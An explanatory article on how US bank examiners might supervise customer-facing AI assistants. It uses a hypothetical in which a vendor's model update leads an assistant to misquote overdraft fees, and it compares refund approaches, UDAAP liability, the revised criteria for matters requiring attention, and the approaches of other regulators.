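Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes arrangements that a bank may document and test for the more consequential uses of AI, from detecting problems and suspending the system to recovery and remediation. The bank should test a fallback at the expected volume, since a call centre with room for 400 more calls can't replace an assistant that handles 5,000 conversations a day.

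A bank may buy its assistant from one company, which builds it on a second company's model. If the second company updates the model, the assistant's answers can change, even though the bank has no contract with that company. Greenberg Traurig reports that, in the OCC's view, a bank generally remains accountable for work it outsources. The bank's contract with the first company should therefore require notice of changes to the underlying model.

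After a failure, the bank needs records to reconstruct what the system did. A second article in the National Law Review recommends preserving prompts and activity logs, and planning how to reverse unauthorised actions. It notes that an agent can alter records or misinform customers without any intrusion for cybersecurity staff to detect, so an incident plan that covers only hacking may never be activated.

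The last step is remedying harm to customers. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC suggests that after a "misfire" a bank may identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm, and have an independent party verify that the work is complete.

### Two weeks of wrong overdraft fees

Suppose a national bank charges $35 for an overdraft. Its assistant, built on a vendor's language model, answers customers' questions about their accounts. On Monday 11 January 2027 the vendor updates the model, and the assistant starts answering some fee questions without looking up the schedule. Over the next two weeks, 20,000 customers ask what an overdraft costs. The assistant tells 5,000 of them $10 and 1,000 of them $50. On 25 January a complaint reaches a manager, who stops the assistant from discussing fees.

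An examiner who arrives in March can't undo the two weeks. What she can judge is whether the bank was prepared and what it did next. Steptoe suggests that relevant material could include risk assessments, limits on autonomous actions, test results, escalation and override procedures, and records of incidents and remediation. Two banks with exactly the same errors could answer her requests very differently:

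| What the examiner asks for | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved purpose | May quote fees only from the current schedule, otherwise transfers the customer | "Answers account questions", in a file that still describes a staff tool |
| Tests | Monthly tests missed the error, so the bank now tests daily and after each update | The vendor tests the model |
| First warning | Complaint on 25 January reached the assistant's owner within an hour | Complaints from 13 January sat in a general inbox |
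| Shutdown | A log shows who switched off fee answers, and when | An email asks the vendor for help |
| Fallback | The assistant displayed the official schedule, as rehearsed in November | Customers had to phone and wait |
| Records | Every conversation, with the model version and the fee schedule then in force | Summaries, because the vendor deletes conversations after seven days |
| Remediation | A search of all 20,000 conversations, with an outside check of the refunds | Refunds for customers who complained |

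Opening a staff tool to customers, as in the first row, is a common way for a low-risk use to become risky. General questions from employees are in Tier 4, and an employee who knows the fees will notice a wrong answer that a customer would miss. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's warning that a use approved for internal research may need further review before it becomes customer-facing.

The examiner should press hardest on the tests, because this error was easy to find. The assistant was wrong about overdraft fees 30% of the time, so ten varied test questions on the first day would have had about a 97% chance of exposing the error. If the bank claims it can switch off fee answers in a minute, she should also ask to watch it do so in a test environment.

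The bank also has to decide how much to refund. Suppose 900 of the 5,000 customers who were told the overdraft fee was $10 later overdrew their accounts and paid 1,200 fees of $35 between them. Refunding the $25 difference on each fee would cost $30,000. But some of these customers would have avoided the overdraft if they had known the real fee, so a fair refund for them is the full $35. Refunding all 1,200 fees in full would cost $42,000. The extra $12,000 is probably less than the bank would spend finding out what each customer would have done. If only 40 customers complained and the bank refunded only them, at $25 each, it would return $1,000.

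The 1,000 customers who heard "$50" are harder to compensate. They paid the bank nothing extra, so its fee records show no loss, but some may have missed a bill or taken an expensive loan to avoid an overdraft. The bank has to write to them to explain the mistake and invite claims.

### The law behind the wrong fees

Examiners can apply existing consumer protection laws to an AI model's errors. The Dodd-Frank Act bans unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP), and the older Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive ones. A statement is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to her decision, such as the price of an overdraft. This holds even if the bank didn't intend to mislead anyone, so explaining that the model invented the price does little to help the bank.

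The Truth in Savings Act separately requires banks to disclose account fees in writing. If this bank's leaflet gave the correct $35, the bank probably met that duty, but an accurate leaflet from three years ago doesn't necessarily make up for a wrong answer today. An assistant that misquoted a loan's interest rate could raise similar questions under the Truth in Lending Act.

Legal 500 reports that the OCC mentions invented statements about fees, rates, account status and policies. It suggests limiting what a system can tell customers automatically, verifying answers when more is at stake, and correcting errors promptly. A bank could ignore all three without breaking any rule, but it would be liable for misleading customers, as Bank of America was for how it treated cardholders.

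### When a weakness becomes a matter requiring attention

Examiners can raise a concern informally, or they can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal finding of a problem that the bank's board and managers have to correct. MRAs are confidential, but unresolved ones can lead to worse ratings and enforcement.

On 2 November 2026, two days before the framework appeared, the OCC and the FDIC tightened the criteria for issuing MRAs. According to Crowell & Moring, an MRA now requires either an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets the rule's criteria for material financial risk. The possibility of a future violation is not enough by itself. An imprudent practice can still support an MRA before any loss occurs if the money at stake is large enough.

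Applied to AI, the standard might work like this:

| What the examiner finds | Basis for an MRA? |
|---|---|
| The bank has no written purpose for its assistant, which has made no known errors | No, this only departs from the framework |
| A test shows that the assistant could misquote fees, but it has not yet spoken to customers | Probably not, since the violation is only possible and the sums are small |
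| The assistant has misled 6,000 customers | Probably, as an actual violation |
| An agent can move $2 billion a day and the bank has never tested its kill switch | Possibly, as a material financial risk, even without a loss |

Departing from the framework can't be enough, because the framework sets no standard. But a missing control is still evidence. If the bank in the fourth row argued that it ran its payment agent prudently, the untested switch would be a good reason to disagree.

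The examiner cannot justify an MRA over the overdraft fees on financial grounds, because a refund of $42,000, or even ten times that, is trivial to a national bank. Her case rests entirely on the customers the assistant misled. If she had visited on 8 January and found the same untested assistant, she could have warned the bank, but the bank could have carried on without acting on the warning.

The consequences also depend on the bank's size. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports that the OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not trigger the same response at a community bank. The OCC has also published its internal policy on MRAs for the first time, so banks can check an examiner's reasoning against it. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many other banks, described its approach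 in a separate statement.

### The argument over waiting for harm

Supporters of the higher bar think examiners had spent too much effort on paperwork. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*, written when the rule was still a proposal, describes past examinations as often being a "check-the-box" exercise. The proposal was meant to focus examiners on real financial risks and stop them from replacing managers' judgement with their own.

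This argument is especially strong for AI. The technology changes so quickly that a control an examiner insisted on in March might be pointless by December, and the OCC expects to keep revising the framework. A small bank that had to document all 16 components for a drafting tool would spend money without protecting any customers. A bank may also test its systems more honestly if a bad result can't become a formal finding. And if every weakness led to an MRA, some banks would keep older fraud controls that harm more people.

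The objection is that the financial criteria cover the bank's losses, whereas AI failures in consumer banking often spread small losses over many customers. The overdraft errors cost most people $25 or $35. A weakness like that will almost never threaten the bank, so the examiner has to wait until it has misled someone. Bank of America's fraud filter was a similar weakness on a much larger scale. The $225 million in fines and hundreds of millions in redress were small compared with the bank's 2021 profit of about $32 billion. An examiner who read the bank's plan on 27 September 2020, the day before the filter started refusing claims, would have seen only a violation that had not yet happened.

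In securities law, the market access rule requires brokers to have working controls, so Knight Capital was in breach before it lost any money. The SEC could in principle have acted on the missing controls in July 2012. The OCC's framework describes comparable controls for AI but doesn't require them, so OCC examiners can't act on missing controls alone unless some other law applies.

Under the new regime, the gap could widen or narrow depending on how broadly future OCC leaders read "material harm", which Mondaq noted the proposal did not precisely define. Staff cuts could also affect the gap, because informal warnings work only if someone checks whether the bank acted on them, and Mondaq reported that the cuts had left the agencies with fewer experienced examiners.

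The restraint seems well suited to missing documents and low-tier tools. It is much harder to defend when a system talks to thousands of customers a day and the bank can't show that anyone can stop it. Under the present rules, an examiner can at least put the concern in writing with a date, so the bank can't claim that the problem was unforeseeable if customers are later harmed. The PRA treated Citigroup's failings as more serious because they followed four years of warnings.

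Examination findings are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check how the standard works in practice. The closest public case from 2025 came from a state attorney general. In July, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included failing to test its AI underwriting models for discriminatory effects. The case concerned what the lender had failed to check beforehand rather than how it responded to a known failure. It is still relevant because the state treated the missing test as part of the alleged wrongdoing, not just as poor practice.

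### How other supervisors approach the same failure

If the bank with the wrong fees had a state charter, its state regulator would examine it alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors published an AI framework for state examiners in September 2026, two months before the OCC's. Steptoe describes it as risk-based and says that, like the OCC's, it generally relies on existing principles instead of new AI requirements. The bank could therefore expect similar questions. Crowell & Moring cites an October Reuters report that all three federal banking agencies were already asking banks about their AI controls.

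Insurance regulators have taken a more standardised approach. Their national association, the NAIC, developed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool for states to pilot in 2026. Its questions cover how many AI systems an insurer uses, how it governs them, how its high-risk systems work and what data they use. Examiners can use the answers to compare insurers and choose which systems to inspect. The answers are less useful for judging a response, because an insurer can describe an excellent review process while its doctors sign denials in batches. To detect this, an examiner would have to ask for review times and the results of tests with planted errors.

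New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks and insurers, has a binding cybersecurity regulation that requires companies to test their incident response plans at least once a year and report certain incidents within 72 hours. An intruder who tampered with the assistant could trigger the reporting duty, but a faulty update from the vendor probably would not. The department also addressed a risk closer to Knight Capital's in its May 2026 advisory on AI. According to Crowell & Moring, the department noted that secure programming may include extra testing and human oversight of AI-written code before a company uses it.

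The UK's FCA has no separate rulebook for AI and relies on duties that apply whatever technology a firm uses. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A firm that finds it has caused such harm must act in good faith to put things right, with compensation where appropriate. A UK bank that discovered the wrong overdraft fees could not just wait for customers to complain, whereas the OCC only suggests that a bank "may" identify everyone affected.

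The larger difference is when each regulator can act. Language models are well known for inventing facts, so a bank that lets one quote fees to customers without testing it is arguably failing to avoid foreseeable harm from the first day. The FCA could make that argument on 8 January, when the OCC's examiner could offer only advice. The FCA would still have to prove the failure, and its case against Citigroup came only after the shares had been sold.
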